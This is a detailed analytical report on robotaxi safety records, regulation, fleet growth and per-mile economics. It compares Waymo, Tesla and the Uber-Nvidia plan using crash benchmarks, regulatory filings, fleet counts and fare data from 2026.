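IIHS researchers made their own human benchmark, which offers a check on this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the human injury crash rate for the San Francisco urban area at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS rate only to about 1.9, which would make Waymo's reduction about 64%. The remaining gap between the benchmarks probably comes mostly from geography, since IIHS covers a wider area and Waymo weights its benchmark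 towards the busiest streets. If that weighting is sound, Waymo's benchmark is fairer for a taxi service that works in dense districts. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, but the 90% reduction depends heavily on how the human benchmark is adjusted.

The IIHS study, a preprint, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report contacts far too minor for a human driver to report to the police, so the three researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

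Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 71% lower than the human rate in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's newer figures are better evidence on cyclists, with nine injury crashes where Waymo would expect 65 from human drivers.

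Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's own mileage figures because no other company publishes enough to make the comparison. They also found that nearly half of the crashed Waymos were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, so they lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures suggest that empty cars explain only part of the improvement.

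Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars over 25 million miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only recent car models, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

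This evidence doesn't yet show how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths alone, and Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistical comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which would mean about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful, sober driver.

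### Why California's collision rate looks worse

Hubbard found that Waymo reported 201 collisions in California to the CPUC in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. Compared with the IIHS figure of 4.06 for human drivers, that rate would suggest that Waymo crashes more often than people do.

The CPUC count includes any contact, however slight, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police. In the IIHS study, only 18% of Waymo's reported incidents were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied to the CPUC count, Waymo would have about one such collision per million miles, close to the 1.28 that IIHS found.

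The CPUC figure is more useful for tracking Waymo over time. Collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter even though the cars drove 18% more miles, and the collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters reported in this format. Collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so the extra miles Waymo drove without passengers do not fully explain the improvement.

### Construction zones and a school crossing

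Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble of 2026 arose on freeways, which its safety comparison leaves out because it has driven too few miles on them. In June the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), in more than a dozen incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The recall was a software update, so the cars did not have to go to a workshop.

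The problem continued after the update. On 11 November the California DMV added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit that barred its driverless cars from freeways. The agency called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. Within a week Waymo stopped all freeway rides, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the two Californian markets. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) gave no end date for the suspension.

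Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, set this order beside the company's crash statistics. The two are compatible, because a car can have a low crash rate on city streets and still handle a closed freeway ramp badly. A mistake at freeway speed near road workers could kill someone even if the first dozen hurt nobody. A closed ramp is also hard for a car that relies on a map, because the map still shows an open road and the car has to give more weight to the signs and cones. Nvidia's software will have to handle closed ramps too, and satisfy a regulator that has just barred the state's most experienced operator from freeways.

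Federal investigators are also looking at how Waymo's cars behave on city streets. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after one struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked SUV and its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact. A human driver might have hit the child harder, but a careful one might have slowed down earlier outside a school. A crash rate is not enough to decide which standard the car should meet.

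Many errors of the kind Uber complained about, such as illegally passing school buses, don't cause crashes, so they hardly affect the injury statistics. They matter to regulators because all the cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in thousands.

### What limits Waymo's growth?

Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, Semafor reported in October, citing people familiar with the plans. It had about 4,000 at the time. Waymo would have to add about 55 cars a day for the rest of 2026 to meet the first target, and about 33 a day throughout 2027 to meet the second.

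Waymo may have enough cars for its first target. It expects to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). With the existing Jaguars, that would make more than 8,000, provided Waymo can fit them out and find depots for them in time. The 2027 target is harder to meet. The United States bans imports of Chinese cars with connected or self-driving software and puts a 127.5% tariff even on those without it, so Waymo needs a supplier outside China. Hyundai says it will build tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, but observers had seen very few of them on the road by October.

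Getting permission to operate in more of California is a smaller obstacle for now. In August the CPUC approved an expansion that covers 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego, up from the five in Waymo's previous filing. Waymo can add territory there faster than it can supply the cars to serve it. The freeway ban is a bigger obstacle, since a wider service area is less useful when cars must cross it on city streets. If the spring pause did cause the summer dip, the CPUC's fourth-quarter figures should show another dip.

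Waymo has not yet lost much territory to local opposition in the two cities. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that people protested after Waymo's cars killed animals, including a small dog, and that San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether self-driving cars may operate in their communities. Fielder had to appeal to the state because cities do not issue the permits. Such a law would threaten Uber and Nvidia at least as much as Waymo, because they would have to win the vote before most residents had ridden in one of their cars.

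Demand may be the first limit on Waymo's growth in California. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there but gave 3% fewer rides, and they had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that the partial return to freeways may have left cars in the wrong places. September's recovery supports the last two explanations, at least in part.

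Waymo's goals for cars and rides assume that demand will keep up. About 4,000 cars now provide half a million rides a week, or 125 each, so 8,000 cars would provide a million if the new ones were equally busy. Waymo could keep the new cars busy by cutting fares or moving them to newer cities, where it has few cars and may have riders waiting. According to Compton, tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened to them.

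## How much does Tesla's manufacturing scale count for?

Tesla can build its own cars, and it made about 1.65 million in 2025, roughly 4,500 a day. Waymo needs thousands of cars from outside China to meet its 2027 target, and Uber and Nvidia have not named a carmaker for their plan.

Tesla argues that its manufacturing scale will decide the contest. Waymo buys finished cars and fits them with lidars, radars and computers, while a Tesla robotaxi leaves the factory complete, with cheap cameras as its main sensors. Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, and Elon Musk promised in October 2024 that it would cost less than $30,000. Uber expects to pay more than twice that for a Lucid robotaxi.

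Tesla also collects driving data from its customers, who own about seven million of its cars, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Musk has long said that a software update could turn many of those cars into robotaxis, but he conceded in January 2025 that cars with an older computer would need it replaced.

### One network from the cameras to the controls

Tesla's older software resembled the conventional system that Nvidia runs beside Alpamayo. In early 2024 Tesla began replacing its hand-written planning rules with a network trained on video of human driving. Engineers call this design end-to-end because one network does everything from reading the cameras to setting the controls.

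Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the network in October 2025. It receives camera video, the planned route, the car's recent motion and sound. By his count, half a minute of this input is about two billion tokens, which the network reduces to two tokens, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration.

In training, an algorithm compares the network's commands with a human driver's and adjusts every layer to reduce the difference, including the layers that interpret the pictures. If good drivers slow down near a child who is facing away from the road, engineers don't have to write a rule for that, because training strengthens the network's response to whatever in the picture predicts the braking. But mistakes are hard to trace, as they are in any single network. Tesla's network can also produce a three-dimensional map of the space around the car for engineers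 to inspect, but a correct map doesn't prove that the network used it to steer. Similarly, the reasons that Nvidia's Alpamayo writes out don't prove that it acted on them.

Customers' cars are most useful for recording rare events. Tesla can programme them to upload clips when a driver brakes hard or overrides the software. Nvidia gained little when it quadrupled its own recordings, so the size of Tesla's fleet probably matters less than how well Tesla selects which clips to collect.

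*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo, without naming Tesla, called the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Some arithmetic supports this view. If a system needed help once every 5,000 miles, most owners would take over two or three times a year and think it nearly perfect. A robotaxi fleet that drove 558,000 miles a week, as Tesla's did in October, would need help about 110 times a week with nobody at the wheel.

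### What Tesla gives up without lidar

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. A network that relies on cameras has to infer distance from an object's apparent size, its motion and the overlap between camera views. This works well for cars and people, which appear constantly in the training video. It is less reliable for unfamiliar objects, or when low sun, fog or dust hides detail. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver assistance after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

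Musk replies that people drive with their eyes, and that lidar can make a car less safe because engineers must decide which sensor to follow when lidar and cameras disagree. Waymo's safety record suggests that this problem, though real, can be solved. Tesla's cost advantage from relying on cameras is also "rapidly dwindling" (Electrek, 2026).

Nvidia's Alpamayo also plans the car's path from camera images, but a Hyperion car has radars and a lidar as a backup. Tesla's cars have no second type of sensor to back up their cameras.

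Tesla also doesn't use the detailed maps that Waymo relies on. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* attributed one Tesla robotaxi's collision with bollards to the lack of such maps rather than to the sensors. Bollards don't move, so a detailed map could have given the car their position before its cameras saw them.

### From a dozen cars to a thousand Cybercabs

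Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y SUVs. Only invited customers could ride, and each car carried a safety operator, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025). Driverless rides began on 22 January 2026.

The driverless fleet then stayed small for months. In May, CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) found 39 driverless Teslas on Robotaxi Tracker, a website where riders log the cars they see, including 27 in Austin, six in Houston and five in Dallas. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August the operators seemed to have left the Austin cars altogether. But The Next Web put the Austin fleet at about 17 cars, down from about 25 in the spring.

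Growth came with the Cybercab, which joined the Austin service on 3 September. Austin had more than 300 of them in October. Three kinds of evidence track the expansion, and they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's own claim | Texas vehicle register | Riders' sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | – | – | 39 driverless cars |
| Late July | 380,000 driverless miles | – | – |
| 1 September | – | 45 Cybercabs, about 269 Model Ys | – |
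| 3 September | 1 million driverless miles | – | – |
| 18 October | 3.1 million miles | – | – |
| 17 November | – | 773 Cybercabs, 734 Model Ys | – |
| Late November | – | 1,107 Cybercabs | 518 Cybercabs |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles | – | More than 1,300 cars of both models |

The September register figures come from 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), and the 17 November figures come from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The last row comes from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, whose car count combines riders' sightings with public data.

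The register is an official record, but Tesla decides which cars to put on it, and a registered car may not be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) compares the registered total with the 518 Cybercabs that riders had logged. Riders will miss some cars, so the number in use was probably between 518 and 1,107.

Tesla's mileage claims also call for caution. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless total rose by 620,000 miles between late July and 3 September. Waymo's cars each drive about 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 100 driverless cars, several times as many as riders had found. Either riders missed most of the fleet or Tesla included test miles, perhaps from Cybercabs that had not yet joined the service.

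The ten million miles announced in December are even harder to interpret, because Tesla did not say whether they include miles driven with an operator aboard. If they are all driverless, the fleet must have averaged more than a million miles a week after 18 October, almost double its best week until then. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast. But the total may also include paid miles with an operator aboard, which had reached about two million by the middle of 2026, based on the totals in Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026).

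In late October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart of weekly driverless miles in Austin, which showed 438,000 for Tesla in the week to 18 October and an average of 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June. Nationally, Waymo's cars drove 3.9 million miles a week in that period, seven times as many as Tesla's did in October. Still, Tesla's weekly driverless mileage had grown about fivefold since August, and no Uber partner has shown similar growth in the United States.

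### Which cities have driverless Teslas?

Tesla does not publish a count of cars by city, and the Texas register doesn't give their locations. The best recent guide is a list of services in Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, from 19 November:

| Area | Model on the service | Who is in the driver's place |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, Dallas | Cybercab and Model Y | Nobody |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | Model Y | Nobody, as far as Kothari's list indicates |
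| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Model Y; Cybercabs due in Miami on 10 December | Nobody, as far as Kothari's list indicates |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Model Y | A human driver |

Texas and Florida have few restrictions on driverless cars. Some of these services were very new. The Dallas Model Ys did not start running around the clock with an empty driver's seat until 11 November.

In California, by contrast, Tesla has a DMV permit to test with a safety driver and a charter licence from the CPUC, but no permit for driverless testing or driverless rides. Its Bay Area service is therefore ordinary ride-hailing, with a human driver who uses Tesla's driver-assistance software and remains responsible for the car. If the software counts as driver assistance, miles driven with it can't also count towards California's 50,000 test miles.

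Nvidia has the same DMV permit as Tesla, so on paper Tesla is no closer than Uber and Nvidia to a driverless service in California, where the two companies want to start. Los Angeles is not on Tesla's list of cities. Tesla's advantage is that it has already run driverless cars elsewhere, which would help with the safety case.

### Eight hours of factory output

On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 robotaxis on the Texas register, 186 more than Waymo. Tesla's factories build about 1,500 cars every eight hours, so production was not what limited the size of its fleet.

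Until September, Tesla's robotaxis were Model Ys, which it already made in very large numbers. In May, it had cars to spare in Austin, the city where it had the most experience. Riders' records showed 56 inactive robotaxis there and 48 carrying passengers.

State approval was not the main obstacle in Texas either, since the state largely leaves it to the company to confirm that its cars meet the legal requirements. That leaves the software, or Tesla's confidence in it, as the main obstacle. Tesla could have put thousands of cars on the road with operators in them, but paying an employee for every car would have defeated the purpose of a robotaxi, so it had to wait until it was willing to run the cars without operators.

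The answer has been less clear since September, because the Cybercab is a new model and its production line could limit Tesla in a way the Model Y's never did. Tesla added 1,062 Cybercabs to the register between 1 September and 26 November, an average of 12 a day. Waymo needs about 33 vehicles a day to meet its 2027 target. Tesla registers cars in batches, including 285 Cybercabs on the last day, so the register is a poor measure of how fast the factory builds them.

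Production still doesn't seem to be the main limit, because riders had seen fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs. A video taken before the Dallas launch showed more than 50 parked in one lot in the city. Each new city also needs charging, cleaning, remote staff and time to check the software on local streets, and more cars don't help with most of that.

If Tesla solves these problems, its factories will matter a great deal. Uber expects just over 2,000 robotaxis from all its partners in 2027, and Tesla registered half that number of Cybercabs in less than three months. Tesla plans to stop making the Cybertruck in Texas by late summer 2027 to free capacity for more Cybercabs. But it can't use them to defend its business in Los Angeles or San Francisco until California lets it run them without a driver.

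### Crashes in the federal filings

By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in its Austin service to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla had not published its exact mileage, but journalists estimated it at 800,000 miles, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. An operator was aboard for almost all of those miles.

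How bad Tesla's robotaxi crash rate looks depends on the human benchmark. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) calculated that it would be nine times the rate for American drivers if they have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Using an estimate that includes unreported crashes, one every 200,000 miles, EVXL put Tesla's rate at 3.5 times the human rate. Fortune (2026) found it was about four times as high, using Tesla's own figure for human drivers.

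Most of Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin were minor. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, counted 17 up to March 2026. Two caused minor injuries, one of which needed hospital treatment.

The latest count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), by a critic of Tesla who writes as Motorhead. Tesla had reported 43 crashes by the end of September, 19 with an operator aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles, so they crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage was rising quickly too, so the increase doesn't show that the driving got worse.

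Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles to the CPUC in the third quarter, half of Tesla's rate. It is tempting to conclude that Tesla's cars crash twice as often, but the comparison isn't fair yet:

- The CPUC's count is broader than the federal one, which NHTSA narrowed in June 2025. Counting Tesla's crashes the CPUC's way could only raise its rate.
- Tesla's cars drove mostly in Texas and Waymo's in California, on different streets and at different speeds.
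- With only 24 crashes, chance alone could put Tesla's true rate anywhere between about 8 and 18 per million miles.
- Nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes by severity as the IIHS researchers did with Waymo's.

Missing mileage data was a larger problem until recently and had limited the IIHS comparison to Waymo. Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, according to EVXL, though Motorhead was able to use them by November.

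Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October. The company claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance. Those estimates are a little lower than Waymo's human benchmark, so they don't look inflated. If they are right, a fleet as crash-prone as human drivers would almost never drive that distance without an injury.

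However, the result does not show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo. At Waymo's injury rate, a fleet would average about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla needs several times as many miles before a clean record would be good evidence that it is as safe.

Tesla's robotaxi record may not be injury-free, either. Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla could exclude it only by defining an injury, or a robotaxi mile, more narrowly than the federal filings do. Testing might explain part of the gap. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* counted eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the launch. Four happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, and the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

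Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in July deserves less weight. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the claim from the company's earnings call, and Tesla did not define "notable". Motorhead counted six crashes involving the driverless cars by the end of June.

Tesla's filings also describe five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crashes involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, and argues that Tesla's cast doubt on its claim to Level 4. The crashes don't settle the question, because a person may drive a Level 4 car away once it has stopped safely by itself. But they suggest that Tesla's software gets stuck in places where staff can't resolve the problem with advice alone, and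 that driving a car over a video link is risky.

### A car with no steering wheel

American carmakers certify their own cars. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can review the certification afterwards and force a recall if it disagrees. That review is unusually important for the Cybercab, because regulators wrote some of the federal standards for cars with manual controls. The Daily Car News' *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (2026) reported that Tesla had not explained how the car meets those standards.

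A carmaker whose design doesn't comply can ask for an exemption, normally for no more than 2,500 cars a year. Tesla registered more than 500 Cybercabs in November alone, and at that rate it would use up a year's allowance in about five months. New federal rules could remove the problem, according to *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026). There is also a mild precedent in Zoox, which had far fewer cars at stake. NHTSA spent more than two years examining Zoox's certification of its car without a steering wheel, then closed the matter in August 2025 by granting an exemption. Waymo mostly avoids the issue by using cars with ordinary controls, and Uber and Nvidia could do the same.

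Tesla wants to sell Cybercabs as well as operate them. In October it said buyers might receive the first ones by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected that a customer would have no way to use one. The car has no manual controls, so an owner can't use it unless Tesla provides the software and permission for it to drive itself.

The objection is strong for a private buyer but weaker for a fleet company, which could put Cybercabs on Tesla's app and share the fares. The company would pay for the cars, much as Uber's drivers do, but depend on Tesla for software, remote staff and passengers. It would also bear the risk that NHTSA rejects the certification, because it could not keep earning fares by putting a person at the wheel.

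### Musk's forecasts

Musk has been predicting a large robotaxi fleet since 2019, and most of the dates have passed:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; roughly 1,300 cars by December 2026 |
| October 2024: Cybercab production before 2027 | In service in September 2026 |
| July 2025: service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area only, with an employee in the cars |
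| Early 2026: seven more markets by the end of June | Driverless cars in two by May; service in five by November |

The third and fourth forecasts appear in a TechSpot report. In November, Tesla was still missing two of the promised markets, Phoenix and Las Vegas, although it had added two that were not on the list, Fort Worth and San Antonio.

The forecasts have become more accurate. The 2019 forecast was wrong by several orders of magnitude, while the early 2026 forecast was wrong by some months and two cities. Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, judged that the Cybercab had joined the fleet on schedule. Tesla seems to predict when it can build a car more accurately than when that car can drive itself.

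Musk has a personal stake in the larger numbers, because the pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation. He also talks of eventually having two million Cybercabs in the United States. Tesla is investing €3 billion in an expansion of its Berlin factory that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, about 900 times the number on the Texas register in late November 2026.

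## What does a robotaxi ride cost to provide, and who earns from it?

A robotaxi company pays for every mile its cars drive, but passengers pay only for the miles they ride. The cost of serving them depends on two numbers:

*cost per paid mile* = *cost per mile driven* ÷ *share of miles with a passenger*

If a car costs $1 a mile to run and carries a passenger for half of its miles, each paid mile costs $2. Tesla designed the Cybercab to make every mile cheap. Uber argues that its riders and human drivers can keep a robotaxi busy, which would reduce the miles it drives without a passenger.

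### The car, its sensors and its computer

The table below spreads the estimated cost of each car over 270,000 miles, assuming the car is worth nothing afterwards. That distance is five years at 54,000 miles a year, about the annual mileage of Waymo's cars.

| Car | Estimated cost | Cost per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace | $200,000 | $0.74 |
| Waymo's Ojai | $75,000–125,000 | $0.28–0.46 |
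| Lucid robotaxi for Uber | $70,000–80,000 | $0.26–0.30 |
| Tesla Cybercab | $23,000–25,000, materials only | $0.09 |

The Jaguar figure and the higher Ojai figure are Morgan Stanley estimates, reported in The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. The lower Ojai figure comes from Gary Black Tracker (2026), an investor's social media account. Both Ojai estimates include about $40,000 for the van itself, so they differ in the cost of what Waymo adds to it. Morgan Stanley estimates $85,000 for the self-driving equipment, according to Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla*. Gary Black Tracker lists $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for the computer, and $10,000 for integration and shipping.

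Waymo's target for the hardware is under $20,000 per vehicle, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (2026). If Waymo has met that target, fitting, shipping and tariffs would have to add more than $60,000 for the Ojai to cost $125,000, so the true figure would probably be closer to $75,000.

Uber and Nvidia have not yet named a car for their plan, so its vehicle cost is unknown. The Lucid is the best stand-in, although Nuro's software will drive it. The price Uber expects to pay for the car may leave out Nuro's charge for the software.

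The Cybercab figure, reported in 虎嗅网's *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), is JPMorgan's estimate of the cost of materials, excluding assembly. At Musk's target price of just under $30,000, the car would cost about 11 cents a mile, still less than half the lowest estimate for the other vehicles.

### Insurance, cleaning and remote staff

Once a car is cheap, other costs matter more. The table compares 虎嗅网's estimate for the Cybercab with one for the Ojai from the website Live in the Future. The Ojai estimate is only a rough guide because it is unsigned. It also assumes a $100,000 car that lasts four years and drives 120 miles a day, so the cost of the car is higher than in the table above.

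| Cost per mile driven | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Car, sensors and computer | $0.57 | $0.085–0.093 |
| Energy | $0.04 | $0.026 |
| Insurance | $0.18 | $0.20–0.35 |
| Cleaning, maintenance and depot | $0.21 | $0.15 |
| Remote assistance | $0.04 | $0.03–0.28 |
| Total | $1.04 | $0.49–0.90 |

Musk's target for the Cybercab is 20 cents a mile, including electricity, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance. On these estimates, insurance alone would use up all 20 cents. Tesla may have become less ambitious, since JPMorgan reported a long-term goal of about 30 cents after visiting Tesla's Fremont factory in August.

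The cost of remote assistance has the widest range because it depends on how many cars one person can look after. 虎嗅网 assumes one person for every five cars in its high estimate and one for every 50 in its low estimate, a ratio Tesla has not yet shown it can reach. The high estimate comes to about $76,000 a year for five cars, roughly the cost of one employee. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four employees, so a service that needed one person on duty for every five cars would pay much more.

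Waymo's data suggest that it needs far fewer remote staff. According to Hubbard, they helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, and less than one per car per day. If each took five minutes, six people could handle the average load across both Californian fleets, though Waymo would need more at busy times. At $40 an hour, their work would cost less than two cents a mile. This estimate would be too low if remote staff also watch cars that are driving normally.

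In December 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated the full cost per mile at $1.43 for Waymo, $0.81 for a Tesla Model Y robotaxi and $1.71 for ride-hailing with a human driver, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's costs are 40% lower, Waymo's safety is 7 times higher* (2025). Molla reports in *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032* that the bank expected Waymo's cost to fall to $0.99 per mile by 2028.

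McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* gives a much higher figure of $8.20 per mile driven, for a typical American city with 1,000 robotaxis. The figure includes citywide and global costs as well as the cost of each car. The global costs presumably include developing the software, which a company has to pay for however many cars it runs. McKinsey thinks the total could fall to $1.30 per mile by 2035 if companies operate at large scale.

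The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai shows how much these shared costs can matter. The broker Daiwa estimated that each of its cars earned a gross margin of about 30%, but the company lost $45.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its robotaxi services brought in $12.1 million.

### Nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty

In California, the share of Waymo's miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The formula shows what this did to the cost of a paid mile:

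| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a rider | 58.9% | 52.1% |
| Cost of a paid mile, as a multiple of a mile driven | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Cost of a paid mile, at $1.43 per mile driven | $2.43 | $2.74 |

A paid mile therefore cost about 13% more. The average passenger in the third quarter rode 4.25 miles, and the car drove another 3.9 miles empty. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $1.43 a mile, a ride cost Waymo about $11.70, assuming the bank counted empty miles as well as paid ones.

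The 13% increase also depends on a mile driven costing the same in both quarters. The increase would be smaller if Waymo had sent the same cars on more empty trips, because it would have spent more on energy, tyres and remote staff but no more on cars. But its fleet was growing, so some of the extra miles were driven by additional cars that it also had to pay for. Remote assistance did not get cheaper per mile, since the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles.

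Waymo drove about five million more miles than in the second quarter, and more than four million of those were empty. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its next passenger. But most of the increase seems to have come from cars with no passenger to collect, since miles without an assigned ride rose 50% in one quarter.

Whether the share of empty miles stays high depends on which of Hubbard's three explanations is right. If Waymo was moving cars into new territory, the empty miles are partly an investment, and the share should fall once people there start booking rides. If the return to freeways had left cars in the wrong places, the share should already have begun to fall, although November's freeway suspension could raise it again. If the fleet has outgrown demand, the problem would last longer.

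### How many rides does each car give?

Dividing September's 51,000 daily rides in California by the 2,100 or more cars that Herger lists gives at most about 24 rides per car per day. The true average must be lower, because the statewide total also includes the new service in San Diego. The same calculation for the whole third quarter gives at most 21.

Herger also reports 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area, which would mean almost 39 per car per day. The monthly total cannot be right, because it is more than Waymo averaged across all of California that summer. It probably refers to the whole state.

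A robotaxi costs its owner money even when nobody wants a ride. A $125,000 Ojai that lasts five years loses $68 in value each day. That adds $2.85 to the cost of each ride at 24 rides a day, or $5.70 at 12. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* contrasts this with human drivers, who can log off at 2 p.m. when demand is low.

### What passengers pay

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, published the most useful comparison in January 2026. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives these average fares for the San Francisco area:

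| Service | Average fare |
|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 |
| Lyft | $15.47 |
| Uber | $17.47 |
| Waymo | $19.69 |

Waymo charged 13% more than Uber, even though it has no driver to pay. The difference had narrowed since June 2025 because Waymo cut its prices while Uber and Lyft raised theirs. These figures are almost a year old, but Gridwise's median of $16.95 for human-driven rides in San Francisco in the second quarter of 2026 suggests that Uber and Lyft fares have not changed much.

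Tesla's low fare is weak evidence of what a driverless ride costs, because these Teslas still carried a human safety driver, according to Obi's own release (2026). The driver's pay probably exceeded the fare on many trips, and Axios thinks Tesla was subsidising the rides. Passengers also waited longer for a Tesla, probably because there were few of the cars.

Fare formulas from other cities show a similar gap. According to ThePricer, a consumer price website, Tesla charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin in March 2026, where some of its cars were already driverless. Waymo's Las Vegas formula is $9.49 plus $1.23 a mile and $0.45 a minute. A 4.25-mile, 15-minute trip would cost about $9 with Tesla and $21.50 with Waymo.

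Waymo also gives regular customers a discount. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan that includes priority matching and returns 10% of fares as credit. A member would have to spend $300 a month, about 15 rides at Waymo's average fare, for the credits alone to cover the $29.99 fee.

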